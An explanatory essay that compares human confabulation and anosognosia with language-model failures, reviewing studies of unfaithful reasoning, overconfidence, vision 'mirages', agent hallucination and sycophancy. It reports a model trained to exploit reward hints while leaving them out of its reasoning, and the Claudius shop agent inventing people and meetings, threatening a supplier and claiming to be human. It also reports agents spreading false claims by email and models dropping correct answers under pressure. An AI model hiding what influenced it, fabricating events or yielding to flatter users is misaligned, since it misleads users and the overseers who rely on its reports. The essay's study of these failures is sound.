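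But the theory fits the shoppers better than it fits a model. People's ideas about why people do things come from watching people, so they are often right even when someone applies them without looking inward. A model that explains itself with these ideas is using a theory about a different kind of system. "I carried the 1" would be a good guess about how a stranger had added two numbers on paper, but a poor one about how Claude 3.5 Haiku added them when it answered at once. If the model had written out the sum step by step, it could have carried the 1, and the description might have been accurate.

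### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that a model writes before answering can shape the answer, so it could show how the model reached its answer more reliably than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers test this reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, the correct answer in every example was option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning in its favour. The researchers read 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. Much as in the stocking study, an option's position influenced the choice, but the explanation cited the option's merits.

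Reasoning models do better, but they still often leave out what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They counted only cases in which the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

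The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced one such case in the model's internal computation. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would give that result, 0.8, and wrote it as though it had calculated it.

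P.S.'s speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, whereas in these cases the hint is in the prompt, and the model can repeat it if asked. A closer human counterpart is Maier's experiment, in which people had seen the cord swing but didn't realize that it had helped them. The model may also omit the hint for reasons unrelated to a lack of access. Post-training rewards answers that look well reasoned, and an answer justified by "the professor said so" does not. Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward, and it learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. That result is equally consistent with a model that can't detect the hint's influence and one that has learned to leave the hint out. In a person, the second would be closer to concealment than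 to confabulation.

### Self-reports that are partly right

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also works as a test of models. If a model has some access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same evidence about that behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply, and trained other models on the same records of behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer story.

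Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) ran a similar test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* but found no advantage. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. If models have self-access, it seems to depend on the subject of the question and perhaps on training.

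Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ruled out borrowed human explanations more directly in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat or holiday to pick, according to randomly generated preferences, with one weight for natural light, for example, and another for quiet surroundings. The training included only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the model's answers corresponded to the weights it had learned. Because the weights were random, the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people want. Further training on accurate reports made the model better at describing its choices, including ones that this training had not covered.

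In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a change to its internal state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word, then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. The model reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from reading its own words.

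Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles a choice-blindness test. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how odd the word looked. Most people in Johansson's experiment accepted a choice they had not intended, whereas the model tended to disown the word unless the pattern had been planted too. The comparison is rough, because "bread" is much more conspicuous than a swapped photograph.

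### A connection lost, or never made

P.S. and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave false reasons in much the same way. In both, the process that produced the words had no information about the real cause and supplied something plausible, with no sign that anything was missing. P.S. lacked that information because of his surgery. Before 1976, his corpus callosum could have carried information about the snow to his left hemisphere. There is no reason to think that the process behind the model's explanations ever had access to the method it uses for addition. Training may have taught the model how people explain sums without giving it that access.

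The healthy shoppers who chose stockings are therefore a better comparison than the split-brain patient for a model that "confabulates" its reasons. The shoppers had not had brain surgery, and they may never have had access to the effect of position on their choice. They also show that an explanation can be wrong without damage to whatever produces explanations.

Even so, the shoppers had a real preference to explain, and the usual theory of human choices was about creatures like them. A model may have no such preference, and the theory may not apply to it, so an explanation that sounds plausible to a human is especially poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. Plunkett and colleagues' results suggest that developers can improve models' explanations by training them on reports whose accuracy can be checked. The researchers could check those reports because they had set the weights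 themselves. For most of what a model does, nobody yet knows the true reason well enough to judge whether its explanation is right.

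## Anosognosia and a model's knowledge of its own limits

The true cause of an action is often hard to establish, but a claim about an ability is usually easy to test. A doctor can ask a patient to raise an arm, and an engineer can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. Patients with anosognosia fail such tests and still insist they have the ability.

*The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes Mrs. M., a 76-year-old Californian who had had a stroke several days earlier. She knew that she was in hospital, that her daughter had brought her there and that it was Tuesday afternoon. She also said she could use both hands, although the stroke had permanently paralysed her left one. She pointed at a student with her right hand when the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked her to, but didn't move when he asked her to use her left. He asked why, and she said she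 hadn't wanted to. A few minutes later she looked at the hand in her lap and said it was her son's, though he was miles away.

Her excuse resembles the reasons that split-brain patients give, but it protects a false belief about what she can do. It is probably not a defence against terrible news, because people whose right side is paralysed after a left-hemisphere stroke have just as much reason to deny their paralysis and rarely do. Exceptions include the patient in *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation*.

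### Why the arm seems to have moved

Several theories of anosognosia start from how the brain controls ordinary movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel like. A process called a comparator checks this prediction against feedback from the body and signals an error if they differ. According to Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, the feeling of having moved comes mainly from the prediction. Healthy people therefore overlook small mismatches and notice only large ones.

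Anna Berti and colleagues propose that patients who deny a paralysis still predict their movements but have a damaged comparator. When a patient plans to raise her arm, she experiences the plan as a movement and gets no signal that the arm stayed still. In 2005, Berti's team reported that such patients had damage in premotor areas that help to check commands against feedback. Kenneth Heilman had suggested instead that patients never form an intention to move, so an intact comparator detects no mismatch. That would explain why they don't notice the paralysis, but not why some feel that they have moved.

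Fotopoulou and colleagues' 2008 experiment supports Berti's version. They tested eight people with a paralysed left arm, four of whom denied the paralysis. The patients saw a realistic rubber hand, which they took for their own. In some trials the rubber hand stayed still, and the researchers asked whether the left hand had moved. The patients who denied their paralysis were more likely than the others to say it had moved, but only if they had been trying to move it themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could report that it had stayed still.

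Eight patients is a small group, but the result is a problem for Ramachandran's own theory. He suggests that the left hemisphere maintains a consistent story about the world while the right hemisphere detects facts that don't fit, so damage to the right hemisphere disables this detection. But a patient who had lost it completely should also have missed the experimenter's failure to move the hand. Smith and colleagues' picture of a language model as a left hemisphere working alone is close to Ramachandran's theory.

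A faulty comparator explains what a patient experiences when she tries to move, but not why she still thinks she can walk after falling on her way out of bed. Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, therefore treat the denial as a delusion that needs two faults. In the version of this theory in *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024), the patient doesn't immediately experience the movement failing, and another impairment prevents her from using evidence such as everyday mishaps to reject the belief. The chapter calls this a "continued-belief" delusion because the patient still believes something that was true before the stroke.

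The chapter lists several candidates for the other impairment, including problems with memory, error detection and working memory. Such a long list makes the theory hard to refute, but the theory offers a reason why one patient who cannot feel her arm fail to move works out that it is paralysed while another never does.

### Signs that the brain registers the paralysis

A patient might deny her paralysis because her brain holds no record of it. Ramachandran tested this in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995) by offering patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task. The two-handed tasks, such as tying a bow, earned a bigger prize. Patients who knew they were paralysed chose the one-handed tasks without hesitation. Those who denied it chose the two-handed tasks on 17 of 18 trials, and repeated failure neither frustrated them nor changed their choice. Ramachandran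 concluded that they had no hidden knowledge of the paralysis.

Another of his experiments suggests the opposite. He poured cold water into Mrs. M.'s left ear, a procedure called caloric vestibular stimulation, which disturbs the sense of balance and makes the eyes move rapidly. She then said that the arm was her own and had been paralysed for several days. When the effect wore off some hours later, she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it. Edoardo Bisiach's team in Milan had already used cold water on a woman who said that her arm was her mother's. She acknowledged the arm as hers for between 15 seconds and two hours, then returned to her old claim.

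The stimulation may work by briefly activating undamaged parts of the comparator, as Berti and colleagues suggest. But a comparator that has just started working could detect only that the arm is not moving now. Mrs. M.'s "several days" suggests that her brain had been recording the paralysis all along. She could also have inferred the duration, since she knew she was in hospital and may have known how long ago she had the stroke.

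Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested indirectly whether patients who deny their paralysis have some knowledge of it. They asked fourteen stroke patients with left-sided paralysis, half of whom denied it, to complete sentences with an unrelated word. This requires suppressing the obvious ending, which should take longer when the sentence troubles the patient. The sentences were about disability, other unpleasant things, or neutral topics. The patients who denied their paralysis were slower on sentences about disability than on other unpleasant sentences, and this difference was larger than in the patients who knew they were paralysed. Yet the deniers rated the disability sentences as irrelevant to themselves. Six of the seven individually showed this mismatch between their speed and their ratings.

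*Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (King's College London, 2010) interprets the result as evidence that information about the disability had entered the patients' memories unconsciously. The delay shows that something about the paralysis affected the deniers' behaviour, but it can't be a simple measure of how much a patient knows, because the patients who openly knew about their paralysis were delayed less. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a similar finding from 2007, in which words associated with paralysis distracted patients who denied being paralysed.

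The way a doctor phrases a question can also matter. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found that some patients who overestimated how well they could walk answered more accurately when asked how well the examiner would walk in their condition ("if I was in your present state"). Whether the question is about the patient or the examiner, the patient needs to know the state of her own body to answer it. In another case, a severely affected woman watched a video of herself failing to use her left arm, and her awareness of her condition returned immediately and permanently. She later said she had kept hoping she could move.

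Not every patient has such hidden knowledge, or at least not every test reveals it. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that some people who deny their paralysis avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb, whereas Ramachandran's patients did the opposite.

### Whether models can predict their own failures

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models could often estimate whether their answers were correct. In many later studies, researchers ask models about tasks the models have not yet attempted, which is closer to asking Mrs. M. whether she can use her left hand.

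Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three companies how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling these tasks apart, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

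The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, one at a time. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar for solving the task and lost a dollar for failing. It could see the results of its earlier attempts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

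GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as failures accumulated, and its average profit stayed near zero. Like Ramachandran's patients, it kept choosing tasks it couldn't do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, even after failing about half their attempts.

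Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chances of success after every step of longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at judging their chances at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at judging their chances than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, so these results may not hold for current models.

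#### Knowledge of the model or of the question

A model can predict its failures better than chance without knowing anything about itself. Hard questions are hard for most models, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model could improve its estimates by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult. *Looking Inward* used a better test, which compared a model's predictions about itself with those of an outside predictor.

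*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which exam questions each would get right. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting which questions Llama would get right. The paper found little sign of private self-knowledge even when the predictor saw the question but not the answer.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) extends this from correctness to behaviour. When models predicted how they would behave on particular test items, the average of the other models' predictions fitted a given model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (+0.35 against +0.24). This comparison somewhat favours the group, because averaging reduces noise. But individual models' answers also fitted their own behaviour (+0.27) barely better than other models' behaviour (+0.25), so their self-descriptions seem to be mostly descriptions of language models in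 general.

The paper also found that broad self-reports predicted a model's behaviour less well than its answers to the same questions about a generic subject. This resembles the finding that patients judged the ability to walk more accurately when the question was about the examiner, except that those patients had to use information about their own paralysis, while a model can answer about a generic subject without any information about itself.

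Other evidence suggests that models do have some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a method from research on animals, which can't report what they know, to test whether models act on their confidence when making choices. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence of this, though the ability was coarse and depended on the context. The advantage that *Looking Inward* found on simple self-predictions is further evidence of self-knowledge. But whatever self-knowledge models have is much too weak to prevent the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured.

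### Describing what is not there

Anosognosia can also occur with blindness. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but they insist that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman with mild dementia who had strokes in this region on both sides of the brain. Her pupils reacted normally to light, but she walked into objects. When asked about the doctor's tie, she promptly gave a wrong description. At meals she felt around the tray for her cutlery and accepted help with eating, yet she denied any trouble with her sight. Near the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark.

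Maddula and colleagues list several possible explanations. The strokes may have cut off the brain's speech areas from its visual areas, so that the speech areas produce answers without visual input. Alternatively, a process that monitors vision may be faulty, or may register mental imagery or signals from other visual pathways as sight. The syndrome is rare, so most of the evidence comes from single cases. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could recognize objects only by touch. After an operation, he said he could see and misdescribed the things his doctors showed him.

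Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, do something similar. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without any picture. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

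The replies were as specific as the answer about the tie. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number (BYR 3342), counted ninety-eight people in a crowd, and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan that nobody had sent. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates between 57% and 75% for fourteen models on a set of 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images.

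A mirage isn't always a hallucination, because the answer can be true. On one medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 44% without them, while guessing among the five options would score about 20%. The text of a question often gives clues to the answer. The reply is still ill-grounded, because the model claims to have seen pictures it wasn't given.

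When Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that when the model answers as though an image were present, it draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. Differences in prompt wording might account for some of the drop. In any case, telling the model that the image was missing changed its approach, but the missing image alone often didn't.

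### Where the comparison holds

Anosognosia is often limited to a specific deficit. A patient may deny that her arm is paralysed while admitting that her leg is, and Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, take such cases as evidence that awareness has separable parts. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that each function may have its own comparator. The models' overconfidence, by contrast, extended across whole sets of programming tasks. It looks more like a poor estimate of ability in general than a failure to notice the loss of one ability.

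The source of the false belief is also different. Mrs. M. had used her left hand for more than seventy years, and her belief was out of date. A model that overestimates how well it can program never could program that well. It may have learned what to say about its abilities from text about people and other AI systems, which would help explain why models' self-descriptions are so generic. Nobody has traced those descriptions to particular training text, though, and later training on successful answers could also encourage overconfidence.

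Mirages fit the comparison better, because they concern a specific kind of missing input. The patient's outdated belief even has a rough counterpart in the model's training. Asadi and colleagues explain that developers train these models on questions that come with pictures, so treating a picture as present would have been right throughout that training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) likewise traces the problem to ordinary training, which never includes a correct response to a missing or irrelevant image. But the model can still use a picture if the user attaches one to the next message, whereas the woman with Anton syndrome could not see the next tie.

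Implicit awareness is the most useful part of the comparison because it shows that a denial doesn't prove the relevant information is absent. Nguyen and colleagues found that a program that reads a model's internal activity can often detect that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* eliminated mirages on blank images by training only small additions to the part of the model that handles language. The part that processes images was unchanged, so it must already have been passing on enough information to distinguish a blank image from a real one.

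A program like Nguyen and colleagues', which researchers call a probe, may find information that the network never uses. In the sentence test, by contrast, information about the paralysis slowed the patients' replies, so it was affecting what they did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) applies probing to mirages by comparing a model's answers with and without the picture and testing whether the model's internal activity shows which answers don't depend on the picture. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show that the model registers the absence of a picture, because it might only detect that the model is relying on the text.

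Claude 3.5 Sonnet's handling of contracts comes closer to the clinical pattern. The model kept predicting success more often than it succeeded, but it accepted only about as many contracts as it could fulfil, like patients who deny their paralysis but stay in bed. However, Barkan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the model became cautious about losing money. Caution could lead it to decline contracts it expected to fulfil, so its refusals don't show that it secretly believed it would fail.

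If the information is present, developers may be able to train a model to use it, though this wouldn't settle whether the original statement was sincere. The training that eliminated mirages on blank images still left some when the model was given the wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also made the model refuse some questions about valid pictures that it should have answered.

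## Acting on a false statement and responding to correction

A patient who says he is late for work may or may not believe it, and his actions help show whether he does. Heading for the hospital exit is better evidence of belief than his words, because leaving takes effort and brings him into conflict with the staff.

The retired psychiatrist who kept walking out of therapy to see her patients and the young lawyer who searched for her files both pass this test. Schnider writes that such people act as obstinately on ideas unrelated to the present as on ideas that do concern it, as one would expect if both kinds of idea feel the same to them. Moscovitch describes one patient who treated the nurses as office staff, and another who repeatedly tried to leave for home in the evening, apparently believing that the hospital was a workplace. Someone who claimed to be at the office without believing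 it would be unlikely to set off for home at the end of the day.

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes twenty patients who all acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to get out or go to work. Some patients with a paralysed side also tried to walk, and staff had to restrain them to prevent falls. The researchers did not attribute these attempts to anosognosia alone, because the same patients were also trying to get to work or do housework.

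Many confabulations don't call for any action, though. A man who is wrong about the date of his wedding has no obvious way to act on the error, so the best evidence of what he believes is how he responds when someone challenges him.

### Henry's four-month marriage

Henry, who said he had been married for four months, is Moscovitch's 61-year-old patient HW. A brain haemorrhage and the operation to treat it had left him with widespread frontal damage. In a 1987 interview he said that he had four children, then laughed and said that this was not bad for four months. He then gave roughly the right ages for two of them. Asked how he had four children so soon, he said that he and his wife had adopted them. When the interviewer pressed him, he added that they had adopted two before the wedding and two since.

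The interviewer then told Henry that, according to his record, he had been married for over thirty years. Henry said this sounded no more reasonable and that he really believed it was four months, though he agreed that it was all very strange. He added that this was his second marriage and that he had divorced his first wife. When the interviewer pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, Henry replied that the first marriage had been invalid.

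Moscovitch regards "four months" as Henry's honest answer and the rest as secondary confabulation, which reconciles that answer with other things Henry knew. Henry must therefore have been checking his statements to some extent. He saw that a four-month marriage didn't fit with four grown children, but he resolved the conflict by adding to the story instead of giving up the claim that caused it.

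Not every patient resists correction like this. Moscovitch writes that patients who hear the truth either cling to their story or readily drop it in deference to the examiner, and seem indifferent either way. In his experience, they become stubborn only when they are acting on the confabulation. Henry said in this interview that he did not remember his wedding particularly well, but in others he described it in some detail. These clinician's observations don't measure how often patients give way, but they suggest that a patient can keep the central claim while the details around it vary.

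### Agents that act on invented facts

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to send emails or run code. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) counts an agent's action as hallucinated if it conflicts with the agent's instructions, the record of what has happened so far, or what the agent can currently observe. Other wrong actions may come from poor planning or missing knowledge.

Much of the evidence concerns code. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests. Many involved a package (a ready-made bundle of code) that did not exist. The models produced ungrounded code in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. Two-thirds of the ungrounded responses contained no warning. When a user asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package, 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2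 supplied an installation command, a set of options and a security tip.

Some other responses are harder to explain as belief. A model would warn that a package might not exist and then write code for it anyway. Presenting the same task as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 points, although the phrasing doesn't affect whether a package exists.

In these tests the user often supplied the false name, and the model accepted it. Models also invent names themselves. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 19.7% of the packages models recommended did not exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate as high as 63.1% for a small Qwen model recommending packages for the programming language Rust. An attacker can register a name that models often invent. If a coding agent then installs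 the package, it may run the attacker's code.

The episode most like clinical confabulation occurred in 2025, when Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March, it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television series The Simpsons.

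The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, it was told there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and stopped claiming to be human.

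Like Henry, the agent invented an event to remove a contradiction. But Henry's adoption story protected his original claim, whereas the agent's invented meeting let it drop its claim. The agent's case was a single episode with a model that is now old, and Anthropic does not know what triggered it.

Acting on a false statement is weaker evidence of belief in a language model agent than in a patient. When the psychiatrist walked out of therapy, her behaviour was separate from anything she said, whereas an agent's email or installation command is more text from the process that generated the false statement. Developers also train agents to complete tasks. The evidence would be stronger if an agent kept acting on an invented fact even when this hindered its goal and after it had repeatedly encountered evidence against the fact, as the psychiatrist did each time she found no patients.

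### How one error leads to others

False claims can also grow when nobody challenges them. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Several Claude models were promoting an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported this to the other agents but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

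Over two weeks, during this project and a later one, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's rejection and the claim of validation, which makes it hard to say that the agent believed either.

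Another agent in the Village, OpenAI's o3, often made up placeholder details, such as a name and password for an account it hadn't managed to create. Tekofsky suspects that when the agent later condensed its memory, it lost the fact that these details were invented. If so, the error is fairly close to one Schnider suggests confabulating patients make, storing a mere thought as if it were a real event.

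*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect of earlier errors by editing chat histories to contain more or fewer of them. Models made more mistakes when their own earlier turns contained more of them. Larger models were more susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in more natural conversations. Across 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, hallucinations became more common in later turns as earlier errors carried over.

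A model continues the text it is given, and a text full of errors makes further errors more likely. This differs slightly from secondary confabulation, because the model's later mistakes need not support the earlier ones, whereas Henry's later statements defended his first.

### Giving up an answer

Models often abandon an answer when someone disputes it, even when the answer is right. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with reasoning switched off. After a model answered an exam question correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average.

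If models yielded because they had reconsidered, objections should also help them correct their mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found little sign of this. Under pressure, two small models dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because almost any change makes a correct answer wrong, while correcting a wrong answer requires finding the right alternative.

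*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed each conversation with and without an objection to separate the objection's effect from ordinary variation. In one of its 240 moral vignettes, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 initial trials, but called it wrong after a user disagreed fairly confidently. Across the vignettes, that kind of disagreement made Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often and GPT-5-mini 38.1 points more often, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5. When the user mildly questioned the answer without stating an opposing view, the effect on GPT-5-mini was only 4.7 points, so a model that changes its verdict under one kind of challenge may keep it under another.

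On arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user expressed a contrary opinion, usually without showing any new calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points, and often reworked the problem first. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would hide this difference.

#### What yielding says about belief

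Patients who act on their confabulations typically maintain them when corrected, whereas models often abandon a false statement after a single sentence of disagreement. This is some evidence against the model having a stable belief in that statement. But models abandon correct answers just as readily, and sometimes more readily. If yielding shows that a model never believed its hallucination, it also shows that the model never believed many of its correct answers.

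Yielding may also reflect a weak belief. Huang and Zhang found that models moved about 40 points more on vignettes where their answers had already varied than on those where they had always given the same verdict. People also yield more easily when they are unsure. Sonnet 5's reversal about the wound is harder to explain this way, because the model had given the same verdict every time.

Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times, unlike DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Kalai. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stay as common or become more common in larger models, while other errors become rarer. However, the test did not vary the wording of the questions, and a model that repeats an error when unchallenged might still change its answer if someone objects.

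A written justification can make an error harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 wrong arithmetic answers as if they were its own. When the user objected, the model abandoned the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often if a faulty derivation accompanied it than if the answer appeared alone. Henry's adoption story may have similarly protected his claim that he had been married for four months. The effect of derivations depended on the model and the kind of challenge, though, and Sonnet 4.6 still corrected many of the faulty ones.

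### Treating confabulation and reducing hallucination

Relatives often try to correct patients who hold firmly to their false statements, but Triviño and colleagues note that these unsystematic corrections can make the problem worse. The researchers therefore designed a short treatment in which patients could see for themselves that they were wrong.

The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient studied twelve items, such as words, news stories or personal photographs, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The patient also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and who had presented it. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original material again to make the correct answer unmistakable. The therapist told the patient to pay closer attention to the material, to think before answering,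 and to give no answer rather than guess.

Ten patients began treatment immediately and ten waited three weeks. The table gives average scores on separate memory tests without feedback.

| Response | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

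Confabulations fell by 2.85 standard deviations (psychologists usually call 0.8 large), and correct answers rose by 1.25 standard deviations. Five patients from the waiting group later completed the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0.

The gains seem to have spread to daily life. According to relatives and therapists, nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on confabulations, while all ten patients still waiting for treatment did so every day. Relatives also reported fewer arguments. There is much less evidence that the gains lasted, because the researchers retested only five patients. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after eighteen months.

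The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned patients by order of referral and later by where they lived, not at random. The therapist knew who was receiving treatment, and no group received a different therapy for comparison. The trial also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so it doesn't show whether the treatment would help most people with Korsakoff syndrome.

After treatment, patients gave nearly twice as many correct answers and left about as many questions unanswered as before, so they did not improve by staying silent. Their scores for learning and recalling word lists did not improve significantly. Triviño and colleagues infer that the patients could still verify memories but hadn't been doing so because nothing felt doubtful. Treated patients were also less certain of the confabulations they still produced.

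Rewarding a model for abstaining works differently, because the model can make fewer errors without giving more correct answers. Retrieval, in which software finds documents for the model to use, is closer to the therapist's method of showing the original material again. With web search, the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 in *HalluHard* fell from about 60% to 30%. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Even with web search, models often cited a real source for something it did not contain.

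Developers can also add a check outside the model. *PackMonitor* checks package names while the model is generating them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined a chain of agents that turned raw figures into an approved report. Checking at each hand-off reduced the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points compared with one check at the end. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, when they were still bare numbers that software could compare with a reference.

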